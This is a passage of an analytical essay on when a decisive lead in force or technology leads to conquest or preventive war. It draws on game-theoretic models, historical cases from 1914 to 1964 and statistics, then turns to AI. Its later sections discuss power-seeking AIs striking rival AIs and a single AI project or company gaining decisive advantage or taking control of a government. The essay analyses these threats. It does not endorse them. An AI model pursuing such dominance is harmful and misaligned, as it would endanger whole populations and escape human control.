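Suppose Alder has 5 units of force, Birch has 3, and a third power, Cedar, also has 3. An attacker needs 1.5 times the defender's force. Alder can conquer Birch or Cedar alone, but not both together, since their combined force is 6 units. If Alder conquers Birch and adds half of Birch's force to its own, it will have up to 6.5 units against Cedar's 3. Cedar therefore has a good reason to defend Birch.

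Cedar may restrain Alder even if it stays out of the war. If Alder loses 3 units while conquering Birch, and needs time to make use of what it has won, Cedar will outnumber it by 3 to 2 and can attack. Alder can therefore attack Birch safely only if it can win with few losses. But this restraint is weakest against the kind of lead that matters most here, because Alder may lose almost nothing in a strike that disarms Birch in one night.

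Coalitions often fail because each member would rather let another do the fighting, which political scientists call buck-passing. Suppose one helper is enough to save Birch, and each bystander loses 1 by helping and 5 if Birch falls. A lone bystander will help. If there are *n* bystanders who can't coordinate and all follow the same strategy, the chance that nobody helps is 0.2 raised to the power *n*/(*n* − 1). That is 4% with two bystanders, 12% with four and 16% with nine. They can avoid this risk by agreeing in advance who will help, but each has a reason to argue that it should be someone else.

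Allies can also make the opposite mistake and bind themselves together so tightly that one member's quarrel draws them all into war. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, argue that states' beliefs about the offense–defense balance determine which mistake they make. When attack looks easy, a state can't risk letting an ally fall, so it joins in at once, as the European powers did in 1914. When defense looks strong, it expects its ally to hold out and leaves others to resist the attacker, as Britain, France and the Soviet Union did in the 1930s.

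On this theory, a lead that everyone recognizes as decisive should produce tight alliances, so a lead is dangerous when bystanders underestimate it. In September 1939, Britain and France declared war on Germany but launched no major offensive while it conquered Poland. By the following June, Germany had defeated France too.

Bystanders may also join the attacker. *Bandwagoning for Profit* (Schweller 1994) contrasts the traditional scholarly view that states balance against a threatening power with the view, common among practitioners, that they join the stronger side. Italy, for example, declared war on France in June 1940, when France was already close to defeat. If Cedar joins Alder, Birch has 3 units against their 8. Even among three equal powers, any two can overwhelm the third, so a new power can create an opportunity for conquest where nobody had a lead. The main obstacle to such an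 alliance is that its weaker partner may be attacked next.

### When luck on the battlefield compounds

Early victories can also make later ones easier. Levine and Modica (2016), in *Intervention and Peace*, model two societies that fight over a region without strong natural barriers. In each period, at most one unit of land changes hands, and the society with more power is more likely to gain it. A society's power depends on its institutions and on how much land it already holds.

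Suppose two sides divide ten units of land, and each side's chance of taking the next unit equals its present share. From an even start, one side wins everything after about nine transfers on average. If land gave no advantage and each transfer were a coin toss, it would take 25 on average. A side that leads 6 to 4 has a 75% chance of winning everything, and one that leads 7 to 3 has a 91% chance. So a balance between equals can collapse without any technological breakthrough.

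In the full model, a defeated society has a very small chance of taking land back. Hegemony (rule over the whole region by one society) is therefore not permanent, but it lasts much longer than the wars between hegemonies. Levine and Modica find that a single state ruled China for 72% of 2,234 years, Egypt for 87% of 1,617 years and Persia for 84% of 1,201 years. The choice of regions partly explains these figures, since people think of China as a single region partly because one state so often ruled it.

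India and post-Roman Europe are exceptions, because several powers survived there for centuries. Levine and Modica attribute this to outsiders who could intervene without much danger of being conquered themselves. England, protected by the Channel, repeatedly supported the weaker side on the continent. Its population was about 8% of continental Europe's, whereas Mongolia, the main outside influence on China, had less than 0.5% of China's. This explanation fits the cases, but it comes after the fact. The model also can't explain why two powers sharing a region fight instead of bargaining, because it makes fighting automatic.

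Outside help can prolong a war as well as prevent a conquest. In Levine and Modica's model, the result depends on how early outsiders step in:

- If they wait until the losing side has almost nothing left, they are too late to save it.
- If they step in somewhat earlier, the front settles near the point where help arrives, with only border skirmishes.
- If they step in earlier still, they keep rescuing whichever side is behind, and the front sweeps back and forth in a long war.
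- If they step in as soon as either side pulls slightly ahead, the front stays near the middle and the fighting is again limited.

A long war with limited fighting can kill a larger share of the population than a short, intense one. Levine and Modica estimate that the civil war in Sri Lanka killed about 20 people per 100,000 each year for 26 years, or about 520 per 100,000 in total, while the 1947 war between India and Pakistan killed about 250 per 100,000 in one year. Saving the weaker side from conquest may therefore lead to more deaths than letting it lose, although a count of deaths leaves out what the losers suffer under their conquerors.

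Adding more societies does not solve the problem. If a region has many societies but only one outsider, that outsider can't reliably protect the two weakest at once, so societies eventually disappear one by one until two are left. Several outsiders, each committed to protecting a different society, can preserve more than two. But a struggle for control of the whole world has no outsiders, so the powers that might stop an attacker are also its possible targets.

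Help must also arrive before the fighting is over. In Rwanda in 1994, rebels took the capital about three months after the genocide of the Tutsi began. Levine and Modica doubt that enough foreign troops could have arrived in time, but Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN peacekeepers there, argued that 5,000 well-equipped soldiers could have stopped much of the killing. If a strike took only one night, only forces already in place could affect the outcome.

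### How a small innovation spreads war

An innovation that shifts the offense–defense balance can set off wars even if it is too small to give anyone a DSA. In *Modeling the Self-Organized Criticality of War Size*, Cederman (2001) simulated 900 states on a grid. Each state divides its forces among its borders and usually attacks a neighbor when it has about 2.2 times the neighbor's forces on their shared border. Victors absorb territory and tax it, so they grow stronger. In the run Cederman describes in detail, only 66 states were left after 500 steps, and the borders had mostly settled.

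He then introduced an innovation that lowers the required ratio by 10%, to about 2. Each state that lacked it had a one-in-a-thousand chance of adopting it at each step. The first wave of conquest destroyed a state that had not adopted the innovation and was surrounded by states that had. One of the states around it fell too, and larger neighbors joined in to take territory. By step 10,000, after a series of wars, six states remained.

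War spreads in the simulation because a state that fights on one border has fewer forces for the others, and because each conquest changes the balance of power for the victor's remaining neighbors. Cederman measured a war's size by adding up the pairs of states fighting at each step. Most wars in this run scored below 50, but a few were much larger, and the largest scored 881. When he repeated the experiment with a larger innovation, big wars made up a larger share of the total.

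The size of an innovation may not reliably predict the size of the war it causes. Krainin and Wiseman's result that war among patient countries spreads through the whole network also suggests this. But Cederman had to adjust his model carefully to produce realistic war sizes, and he thought it more warlike than modern Europe. The model's states can't break apart into smaller ones, and nobody in it invents a defensive technology that reverses the shift.

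Cederman's model also leaves out alliances. In trial runs with strictly defensive alliances, the system became calmer and the large wars disappeared. This did not suit his aim of reproducing the large wars in the historical record, but it suggests that coalitions can stop the chain reaction if they form reliably.

### Attack time, defense time and lag

In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether competition between advanced AIs would leave one survivor or several. They consider AIs that plan strategically, seek power and can act on their own. The first such AI (the leader) may attack the second (the laggard) before the laggard can protect itself.

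Three quantities determine the outcome in their basic model:

- *A* is the time the leader needs to develop and carry out an attack.
- *D* is the time the laggard needs to develop a defense.
- *L* is how far the laggard is behind the leader.

If both take equally long to become capable of attack or defense, that time cancels out. The leader can strike *A* days after it becomes capable, and the laggard is safe *L* + *D* days after that same moment. A single survivor therefore results when

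*A* < *L* + *D*.

Suppose the laggard is 60 days behind, an attack takes 6 days and a defense takes 3. The leader strikes on day 6, but the laggard would not be safe until day 63, so only one AI survives. Now suppose the laggard is 15 days behind and an attack takes 30 days, while a defense still takes 3. The laggard is safe on day 18, 12 days before the leader can strike, so both survive.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also allow for uncertainty about these times. With standard deviations of 3 days for the lag, 3 days for the attack and 1 day for the defense, the chance of a single survivor is practically 100% in the first example and about 0.3% in the second.

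Defense must be quicker than attack by at least the length of the lag. This requirement favors the leader, but the model also assumes that a finished defense works forever against every attack. If the leader can keep inventing new weapons, the laggard may have to win this race repeatedly.

Whether the leader attacks depends partly on how bad failure would be for it. Suppose victory is worth 1 to the leader and leaving the laggard alone is worth 0.5. If a failed attack is worth 0.4, the leader attacks when its chance of success is above one in six. If a failed attack is worth 0, it attacks only when its chance is above one half. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore recommend making failed attacks worse for the attacker, for example through retaliation or the loss of trade.

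They doubt that the two AIs could bargain instead, because the leader could take the laggard's concessions and then attack. This commitment problem is less serious if trade gives the leader a lasting reason to keep the bargain.

Adding AIs makes an attack less attractive. To be the only survivor, the attacker has to defeat every rival before that rival can defend itself, and divide its resources among the attacks. If it has an independent 90% chance against each, it has a 66% chance of defeating four rivals and a 39% chance of defeating nine. The leader for whom failure is worth 0 would therefore attack four rivals but not nine. But the chances may not be independent. If all nine rivals run similar software, one flaw could expose all of them.

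An AI that is unsure whether it is the leader has a further reason to defend. A laggard's attack can defeat a leader that is building a defense only if *L* + *A* < *D*. In the second example, *L* + *A* is 45 days and *D* is 3, so the laggard's attack would fail. An AI that attacked because it wrongly believed it was ahead would waste its time, and could be destroyed before it finished.

### Would the most ruthless attack first?

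These results suggest that spreading advanced AI among many holders would make conquest harder. But people on AI forums often worry that it would also give the most ruthless holder a chance to strike first. If each holder has a 1% chance of being willing to attack everyone else, the chance that at least one is willing is 10% with ten holders and 63% with a hundred. The attacker might hide in a remote place, build factories that copy themselves, and attack while more scrupulous holders are still reluctant to put all their resources into weapons.

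The usual reply is that a lone attacker faces far greater combined resources, and that the defenders can use the same technology to grow. The strength of this reply depends on how soon the defenders notice the attacker's growth. Suppose the attacker starts with 1% of all resources and doubles them every month, while everyone else's resources double every two months. The attacker catches up after about 13 months. If the others discover its growth after six months and match it from then on, the attacker stays at about 8% of their combined resources.

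This comparison assumes that the side with more resources wins. It is easier to build a nuclear weapon than a city that can withstand one, so a ruthless attacker might do enormous damage with no chance of ruling afterwards. Having many powers therefore protects much better against a singleton than against a catastrophe.

Some writers expect several rival AIs to coexist indefinitely. They think a singleton could emerge only if the first AI improved much faster than its rivals and used its lead to take control before they caught up. Otherwise the rivals would unite against it. They compare this to multiplayer strategy games, in which a bigger empire grows faster but the other players see the danger and form a coalition.

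The number of rivals needed to outweigh a leader depends on how fast resources grow. If everyone's resources double every *T* months and the leader is *L* months ahead, the leader always has 2^(*L*/*T*) times as much as each rival. With a three-month lead and a doubling time of six months, it has about 1.4 times as much, so two equal rivals together outweigh it. With the same lead and a doubling time of one month, it has eight times as much, so outweighing it takes nine equal rivals.

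Strategy games make coalitions look easier than they are, because players can talk instantly, usually care only about winning, and lose only an evening if they make a mistake. Coalitions in these games often form two large blocs of nearly equal strength. Pooling strength in this way makes a decisive lead less likely. If ten powers have an average strength of 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and five of them join each bloc at random, the gap between the blocs averages about 5% of a bloc's strength, compared with 11% between two single powers.

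There is reason to doubt that a coalition strong enough to prevent conquest will also keep the peace. In *Bipolarity and War*, Wayman examined the major powers from 1816 to 1965 and separated two things that people often call bipolarity. He found that wars tended to be smaller when military and economic power was concentrated in two states, but that war was more likely to break out when alliances were clustered into two blocs. These are correlations among a small number of powers, and states may form blocs because they already expect a war.

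## What did states do when such windows opened?

Records of leaders' deliberations sometimes show what they expected to lose by waiting, which correlations like Wayman's can't. Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 went to war when their leaders expected their position to worsen soon. The United States had comparable opportunities against the Soviet Union after 1945 and against China in 1963–64, and took neither. Studying only wars would make temporary leads look more dangerous than they are, because it would leave out the windows that closed without war. These four cases are too few to show how often windows end in war, but they allow a comparison of what leaders considered.

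Under Powell's condition, which is only a rough guide here, a patient state attacks when its chance of winning is about to fall suddenly by more than *c*/(1 − *c*), where *c* is the fraction of everything at stake that war would destroy. If war would destroy half or more, no fall is large enough. None of these governments put its expectations in these terms, so any odds given below are only illustrations.

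### Germany in 1914

In the summer of 1914 Russia adopted a rearmament program that would enlarge its peacetime army by about 40% by 1917. By then, new railways, built partly with French loans, would bring that army to the front in about 18 days, nearly as fast as Germany could deploy its own. Germany planned to defeat France in about six weeks and then move its troops east, and the plan would fail if Russia could attack in strength before then.

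Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, wanted war before Germany's enemies became too strong. The foreign minister, Gottlieb von Jagow, later said that Moltke told him in the spring of 1914 that this would happen in two or three years, and that Germany should fight a preventive war while it still had a reasonable chance. Jagow declined. On 18 July he wrote to the German ambassador in London that Russia would be ready in a few years and would then crush Germany by numbers, but that he did not want a preventive war. Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg conceded in 1918 that the war had been preventive in a certain sense.

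Historians disagree about how much this motive explains. The political scientist Dale Copeland made Germany the test case of his book *The Origins of Major War* (2000). According to Wikisum's *Copeland*, an anonymous set of student notes on the book, he concluded that Germany deliberately provoked a crisis that would lead to war with Russia and make Russia look responsible. In his theory, a declining state chooses whichever policy, from accommodation to war, gives it the best chance of survival. It accepts more risk when its decline is deeper and more certain. Among several great powers, it is more likely to start a major war if it is much stronger than each of the others individually. Germany in 1914 arguably fits, since it had the best army in Europe but far less land and manpower than Russia.

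Fritz Fischer, whose books of the 1960s reopened the question of German guilt, put more weight on Germany's drive to dominate Europe. Other historians think Bethmann was gambling on a diplomatic victory. In their view, he hoped Russia might abandon Serbia and damage its alliance with France, but if it did not, he preferred war in 1914 to war in 1917. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads responsibility across several governments.

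The best-known evidence for a deliberate preventive war is also weaker than it looks. Jagow's account of Moltke's remark and Bethmann's admission both date from after the war began, when Jagow and Bethmann had reason to present it as unavoidable. The letter of 18 July predates the war and shows that fear of Russia's growth was real at the time, but it fits the gamble better than a settled plan for war.

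Suppose German leaders gave themselves a 60% chance of winning in 1914 and a 30% chance in 1917. By the yardstick, war made sense if it would destroy less than about 23% of what was at stake. A six-week campaign in France might have met that test. The actual war killed about two million German soldiers and ended with the fall of the monarchy. The plan depended on limited destruction, which Moltke, who was in charge of it, doubted. He had warned the Kaiser years earlier that the next war would be long and exhausting.

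### Japan in 1941

Japan faced declines in both its naval strength relative to the United States and its oil supply. In July 1940 the US Congress authorized enlarging its navy by about 70%. Japan's fleet was about 70% as large as the American one in late 1941, and its planners expected the ratio to fall to about 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944. After Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina in July 1941, the United States froze Japan's assets, which in practice cut off the source of about 80% of its oil. Japan's oil reserves would last roughly two years, or less if it went to war.

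On 5 November 1941, Prime Minister Hideki Tojo told a conference held before the emperor that in two years Japan would have no oil for military use and might become a third-class nation if it just sat still. The conference set a deadline for negotiations, and on 1 December the government decided on war.

Japan's leaders planned to seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies, fortify a ring of islands and hold out until the Americans tired of the war or Germany defeated Britain. They did not expect to conquer the United States. Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, had told the emperor in July that he was not certain of winning at all. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had promised success for six months or a year and said he had no confidence in what would follow.

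So Japan attacked without anything like a DSA. In the model, even a poor chance may be worth taking if it is about to vanish. But if Japan's chance was 20% and would soon be zero, war would meet the yardstick only if it destroyed less than about 17% of what was at stake, and a war against an economy at least five times as large was unlikely to destroy so little.

The terms of peace explain more of Japan's decision to attack. The United States wanted Japan to withdraw from China, where its army had been fighting since 1937, and the generals who dominated the Japanese government considered this intolerable. This resembles Powell's case of a ruling faction that would lose more from a settlement than its country would. Japan also faced a commitment problem, because even if a deal had restored the oil, the United States could have cut it off again once its new ships were finished and Japan was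 less able to resist.

### The American atomic monopoly and after

The United States had the clearest technological lead of modern times, but at first it had very few atomic bombs. The American figures below come from government data released decades later, and the Soviet figures are outside estimates.

| End of year | American warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
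| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1951 | 438 | 25 |
| 1952 | 841 | 50 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 120 |

In 1948 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff set up a committee to assess what an atomic air offensive could achieve. As the historian David Holloway recounts, it reported in May 1949 that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union, and the planners adopted that assumption in their next emergency war plan. The committee estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. The Soviet Union had lost about ten times as many people in the Second World War and still won. In such a war, the Soviet army would probably also have overrun Western Europe.

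The monopoly was not a DSA by the definition used here. It gave the United States the power to do terrible damage but no way to disarm the Soviet Union or control it afterwards. It did not even stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948.

Some Americans nevertheless wanted to use their country's atomic lead before it was gone, as did Bertrand Russell, who argued for threatening war. In a 1946 memorandum, General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, wrote that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would not let any power that was not a firm ally make atomic weapons. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, publicly called for starting a war to secure peace, and the State Department disowned the speech. A few days later the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, for telling a reporter that he could destroy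 the Soviet Union's atomic bases in a week if ordered to.

NSC-68, a secret policy paper that American officials finished in April 1950, rejected preventive war even though it estimated that the Soviet Union would have 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954, enough to do serious damage in a surprise attack. It argued that an atomic attack alone would probably not make Moscow surrender, that Soviet forces could still take most or all of Eurasia, and that many Americans would find such a war morally repugnant. The paper recommended a rapid military buildup instead. It did accept preemption, calling for the United States to strike first, if possible, once a Soviet attack was already on its way.

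*Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study in the Pentagon's archives, contends that preventive war "never got a serious hearing" and that the most important reason was probably a moral aversion to starting wars. The aversion was real, but it also makes the record hard to interpret. The historian Gian Gentile finds that the idea of preventive war was widespread among planners of strategic air war, and that its advocates were often cryptic because striking first offended a powerful American ideal. If so, the lack of open debate is weak evidence that leaders never considered it.

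Both military and moral objections weighed against attacking in 1950, so we can't tell from that decision which mattered more. The next few years provide better evidence. From 1950 to 1953, the American lead over the Soviet Union grew from about 300 warheads to more than 1,000, although the ratio fell from about 60 to 1 to about 10 to 1. The best opportunity for a disarming strike may therefore have come after the American monopoly ended, while the Soviet Union still had few ways to hit American cities. In September 1953, President Eisenhower asked in a memorandum whether a duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the most favorable moment. His administration formally rejected preventive war at the end of 1954.

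That decision is also hard to attribute to morality alone. If a strike had missed even a few bombs, the allies could have lost London or Paris. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) concludes that no American president facing the actual prospect of nuclear war has believed that dominance was achievable or safe. The paper argues against current American plans to seek such dominance, so it is not a neutral source, but Eisenhower's choice is consistent with its conclusion.

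### The United States and China in 1963–64

China's nuclear program was a much easier target than the Soviet arsenal because it had a few known sites and no bomb. One adviser recalled that President Kennedy thought the first Chinese test was likely to be the worst event of the 1960s. In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, Burr and Richelson (2000) used declassified documents to trace what his administration considered doing about the program.

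In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs listed options for forcing China to sign a treaty banning nuclear tests. They ranged from sabotage and blockade to a South Korean invasion of North Korea and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. General Curtis LeMay, their acting chairman and a famously aggressive officer, nevertheless called the open use of force unrealistic. One reason was a commitment problem, since nobody could be sure that China would keep a promise made under duress. He also expected retaliation and escalation unless the Soviet Union approved.

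Kennedy therefore tried to bring in the Soviets. In July 1963 his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about acting to limit China's program or accepting American action to do so. Khrushchev wasn't interested and suggested that the bomb would make China more restrained. Other ideas were wilder. The National Security Archive's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) cites an official's diary entry from that June recording talk of an "accidental drop" on the Chinese plants. In September, Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed a commando raid. Kennedy asked whether planes carrying 300 to 500 men to a site as remote as Baotou would be shot down on the way.

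By December the Joint Chiefs had a plan to bomb the sites with conventional weapons, but it needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack instead. *Destruction of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, a paper that the arms control official George Rathjens wrote the following year, also reports that an open non-nuclear attack would have to be "relatively heavy".

Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, then examined how much a Chinese bomb would change and what an attack would achieve, questions that advocates of a strike had largely skipped. In 1963 he concluded that a bomb would not alter the balance of military power in Asia, because American forces could reach China and China could not reach the United States. In April 1964 he warned that the United States might not know of all the relevant sites. Even a successful attack would delay China's program by perhaps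 four or five years, and China would probably rebuild underground. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and much of the world would condemn an unprovoked attack. He judged the threat too small to justify high military risks or great political damage.

On 15 September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that it was better to let China test than to attack without provocation, and the president approved. They approached the Soviet ambassador once more, and he said that Chinese nuclear weapons had no importance for either superpower. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

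In the model's terms, Kennedy and Robert Johnson disagreed mainly about the size of the shift. If the bomb would change little, even modest drawbacks were enough to rule out an attack. An attack would also have delayed the bomb only briefly, and in the earlier worked example, Alder gained nothing by defeating a Birch that recovered within five years. The approaching election, in which President Johnson was running as the candidate of peace, was another reason not to attack, though Burr and Richelson think nobody can say how much it mattered.

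The test also showed that an attack might have hit the wrong plant. American analysts had assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, and they had mistaken the plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. The bomb used uranium from Lanzhou. Robert Johnson thought the Lanzhou plant was unfinished and perhaps impossible to finish, but it had already produced weapons-grade uranium in January 1964. A raid on Baotou that summer would probably not have delayed the first test.

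Rathjens thought Johnson was too relaxed, since losing two or three major cities would hurt the United States far more than it would hurt China. But Burr and Richelson find that the forecast that a nuclear China would be cautious proved far more accurate than Kennedy's fears. One good outcome counts against the claim that the threat was intolerable, though it doesn't prove that the risk was small.

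### What separated the wars from the windows that closed?

| Case | Shift that leaders expected | Chance of a decisive result | Expected cost of attacking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1914 | Large, by 1917 | Moderate if Russia was slow | Low in the plan, high in Moltke's warning | War |
| Japan, 1941 | Large, by 1943–44 | Low | High, but withdrawal from China also seemed ruinous | War |
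| United States and Soviet Union, 1950 | Large, by 1954 | Low | Probable loss of Western Europe | Buildup |
| United States and China, 1964 | Large to Kennedy, small to the State Department | Low, with a delay of four or five years | Retaliation and condemnation | Acceptance |

The powers that went to war differed from the others more in what they expected to happen if they waited than in the size of the shift they expected or their chance of success. NSC-68 also predicted a large shift, and no power clearly had a good chance of success. Germany and Japan expected that waiting would leave them at the mercy of rivals with more men or more industry, and saw no way to keep up. The United States had the world's largest economy and could respond to Soviet bombs by building more of its own. This fits one of Copeland's main hypotheses, that a declining state takes more risks when it is inferior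 in economic and potential power.

But four cases can't rule out other explanations. Generals in Berlin and Tokyo had great influence over the decision to go to war, while civilian leaders in Washington silenced the officials who called for it. The attacking powers were also in disputes over land or influence they were unwilling to give up. Either difference could explain the pattern.

### How often do such fears lead to war?

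In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter found that preemption was the main motive in only three of the 67 interstate wars from 1816 to 1980: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. Reiter argued that the political damage of being seen as the aggressor often keeps leaders from striking first even when they fear an attack.

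Preventive motives appear to be much more common than pre-emptive ones. *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* estimates that the two kinds together made up between 19% and 33% of 79 major interstate wars since Napoleon's time, with a best estimate of 29%, or about 23 wars. If Reiter's count is roughly right, most of these were preventive. The combined share was 15 to 18% from 1815 to 1900 and 30 to 39% after 1945.

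The width of these ranges shows how much the classification of wars depends on judgment. Reiter classes the First World War as preemptive, while Van Evera classes Germany's part in it as preventive, and the documents offer support for both views. The figures are also shares of wars rather than of windows, so they don't show how often a window led to war.

Research on nuclear programs comes closer to supplying the missing cases. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2010) covers every known case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. In its statistical analysis, attacks and serious plans were more likely when the two states had already fought each other, when the state seeking the bomb was highly autocratic, and when their foreign policies diverged.

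The coefficient for past violent conflict was 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, an entry in a register of replications, records that another team obtained the same figures from the original data and code in 2020, which confirms the calculations but adds no new cases.

Fuhrmann and Kreps found that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attackers. This seems to contradict the case of China in 1964. Fuhrmann himself writes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that the United States spared the Chinese and North Korean programs partly because of the military consequences of attacking, and that India called off a raid on Pakistan in the 1980s partly because it feared condemnation. A likely explanation is that the threat leads a government to consider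 an attack, whatever the consequences, but the consequences then decide some close cases when it chooses whether to carry one out.

Fuhrmann's history describes many cases in which a state considered attacking a rival's nuclear program but did not. Egypt planned to destroy Israel's Dimona reactor in 1967. The Soviet Union considered striking China's program during the border fighting of 1969, and asked for American help against South Africa's in the 1970s. The United States came close to bombing North Korea's in 1994. States have struck nuclear programs more than a dozen times since 1941, but mostly during wars that had started for other reasons. The clearest exceptions in his account are Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, each against a single essential reactor. He thought Iran would be a much harder target because it had many sites, but Israel and the United States bombed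 its nuclear facilities in June 2025.

These strikes also tend to achieve less than their planners hope. The political scientist Rodger Payne reports that Reiter later concluded that preventive strikes "generally fail". Payne also quotes a research group's finding that the 1981 raid drove Iraq's program underground and accelerated it.

Williams runs a broader test in *Commitment Problems*, a chapter of an online teaching text, using pairs of states from 1816 to 2010 that were neighbors or included a major power. For each pair and year, he calculates how much the ratio of their capabilities will change over the next year, on a scale from 0 to 1. If one of two equal states grows by a tenth while the other stays the same, the score is about 0.09. He finds that a militarized dispute is more likely to begin when a larger shift is coming. The result is statistically significant, but he calls the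 practical difference negligible.

This evidence is useful for understanding ordinary changes in power but of little use for understanding decisive leads. The average score was 0.08, whereas a fall from a four-to-one advantage to equality within a year would score 0.75. The capability index Williams uses is based on measures such as population, steel production and military spending, so it would barely change if a state acquired an atomic bomb or a sensor that found every hidden launcher. The test also uses the shifts that actually occurred, which leaders may not have foreseen and which the disputes themselves may have caused. And many of the disputes were only threats or minor clashes.

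### Were the windows real?

Van Evera concludes that real first-move advantages, like real windows, are very rare, but that governments often see large ones. He attributes several famous wars to excessive optimism. Japan in 1941 underestimated America's will to fight. Germany in 1914 was too hopeful about which countries would join its enemies, and the hurry of the July crisis gave Britain little time to correct Germany's mistake.

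The decline was real in both cases. Russia was building up its army, and the United States was about to outbuild Japan. The worse error was the belief that attacking now offered a tolerable chance of success with tolerable losses. A window exists only if both the coming decline and the present opportunity are real, and leaders who fear the future have a reason to be hopeful about attacking now.

The record of states that started wars gives this view some support. Lindley and Schildkraut find that initiators won 55% of 79 large interstate wars between 1815 and 1991, but only 43% of the 47 since 1900 and 33% of the 23 since 1945. These figures imply that initiators won nearly three-quarters of the wars before 1900. Lindley and Schildkraut assume that states start wars intending to win them, so they treat defeats as a measure of miscalculation.

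That measure overstates the errors. A state that correctly puts its chance of winning at 60% will still lose 40% of the time, and a declining state may have good reason to fight at 50% if its chance will soon fall to 10%. But the model doesn't easily explain why attackers have done so much worse over time. They became either more desperate or worse at judging their chances, and the many invasions that were supposed to be short suggest that bad judgment played a large part.

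A lead can be dangerous even when its holder sees no way to use it. In late 1961 Soviet leaders learned that the United States knew it was far ahead in nuclear weapons. Van Evera argues that they feared the United States would use this superiority to subjugate them, and so recklessly placed missiles in Cuba the next year. Although Kennedy had a far larger arsenal than Khrushchev, he chose a blockade over the air strike some advisers wanted, and he settled the crisis partly by secretly promising to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

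## Could advanced AI open such a window, and for how long?

Kennedy did not think he could use the American nuclear lead that Khrushchev feared, but some writers on AI expect a future lead in AI to be usable. To use it, one power would have to get well ahead, turn its lead into weapons, disarm nuclear-armed rivals with them, and then keep control. Researchers can measure leads in AI at least roughly. Nobody has ever disarmed a nuclear power by force, so the later parts of the claim rest on engineering arguments and historical analogies.

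### When would a lead of months be enough?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that if AI systems rapidly improve their own successors, a lead of "mere months could be decisive". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as saying that those months could separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, reached a similar conclusion for gradual progress. He started from Paul Christiano's forecast that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the entire world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he gave the Germany of 1939 about a 90% chance of defeating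 the entire world of 1910. If technology moves 10 times faster, a three-year lead should give the same advantage as a 30-year lead did then. If it moves 100 times faster, a lead of less than four months should be enough.

In Kokotajlo's model, one project can get that far ahead without out-inventing the rest of the world, because everyone can use public discoveries but only the leader can use the ones it hides. England tried to keep its early industrial technology at home and failed, because spies and entrepreneurs carried it abroad. But Kokotajlo thought that a single company would leak less than a whole economy, and that spying would not speed up along with research. He noted that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. He put the chance that a single AI project would be able to gain a DSA at 30% or more.

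In his illustrative scenario, he equates the leader's six-month lead with 15 to 150 years at the industrial pace, but his own multipliers give 5 to 50 years. Only the upper part of that range reaches the 30 years he needs.

He later found a worse mistake, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused the number of secret ideas the leader has with the time its rival would take to catch up. If the leader has 300 ideas its rival lacks, and everyone gains 100 a year, the lead is three years. If shared discoveries then make everyone ten times faster, the rival can gain 300 ideas in less than four months. The lead needed for conquest falls from 30 years to three, but the actual lead shrinks by the same factor, so the leader is no closer to a DSA.

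The leader in AI development stays the same amount of time ahead of its rivals only if nobody shares their progress. Kokotajlo compares this case to two cars that join a highway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart. If most progress is public, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, and the gap in seconds shrinks.

The outcome then depends on how much of the useful research the leader does itself and hides. In the example, a lead worth 30 years at the old pace takes 3,000 secret ideas, 2,700 more than the leader has. Suppose the world now produces 1,000 ideas a year and rivals never rediscover the hidden ones. A leader that produces and hides 10% of the total needs 27 years, and one that hides 30% needs nine. If progress is 100 times the old pace instead of 10 times, these times fall to 2.7 years and about 11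 months.

Kokotajlo now says that his original argument was wrong and that widely shared progress makes a decisive strategic advantage unlikely. But he thinks a company that held 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of an acceleration lasting several years would probably have enough to gain one. In the example, this holds only near the top of his range of speeds. He also imagines such a company taking control of its own government through lobbying and worse means, instead of fighting it. Christiano had agreed that a major country, as opposed to a company, could get far enough ahead to win a war easily.

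### How large are the leads?

In his review, Kokotajlo called technological leads of 0.3 to three years reasonably common, and thought a lead that long in AI research was plausible. Public tests show roughly how the leading companies compare. But Rendall and colleagues point out that analysts can't count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong.

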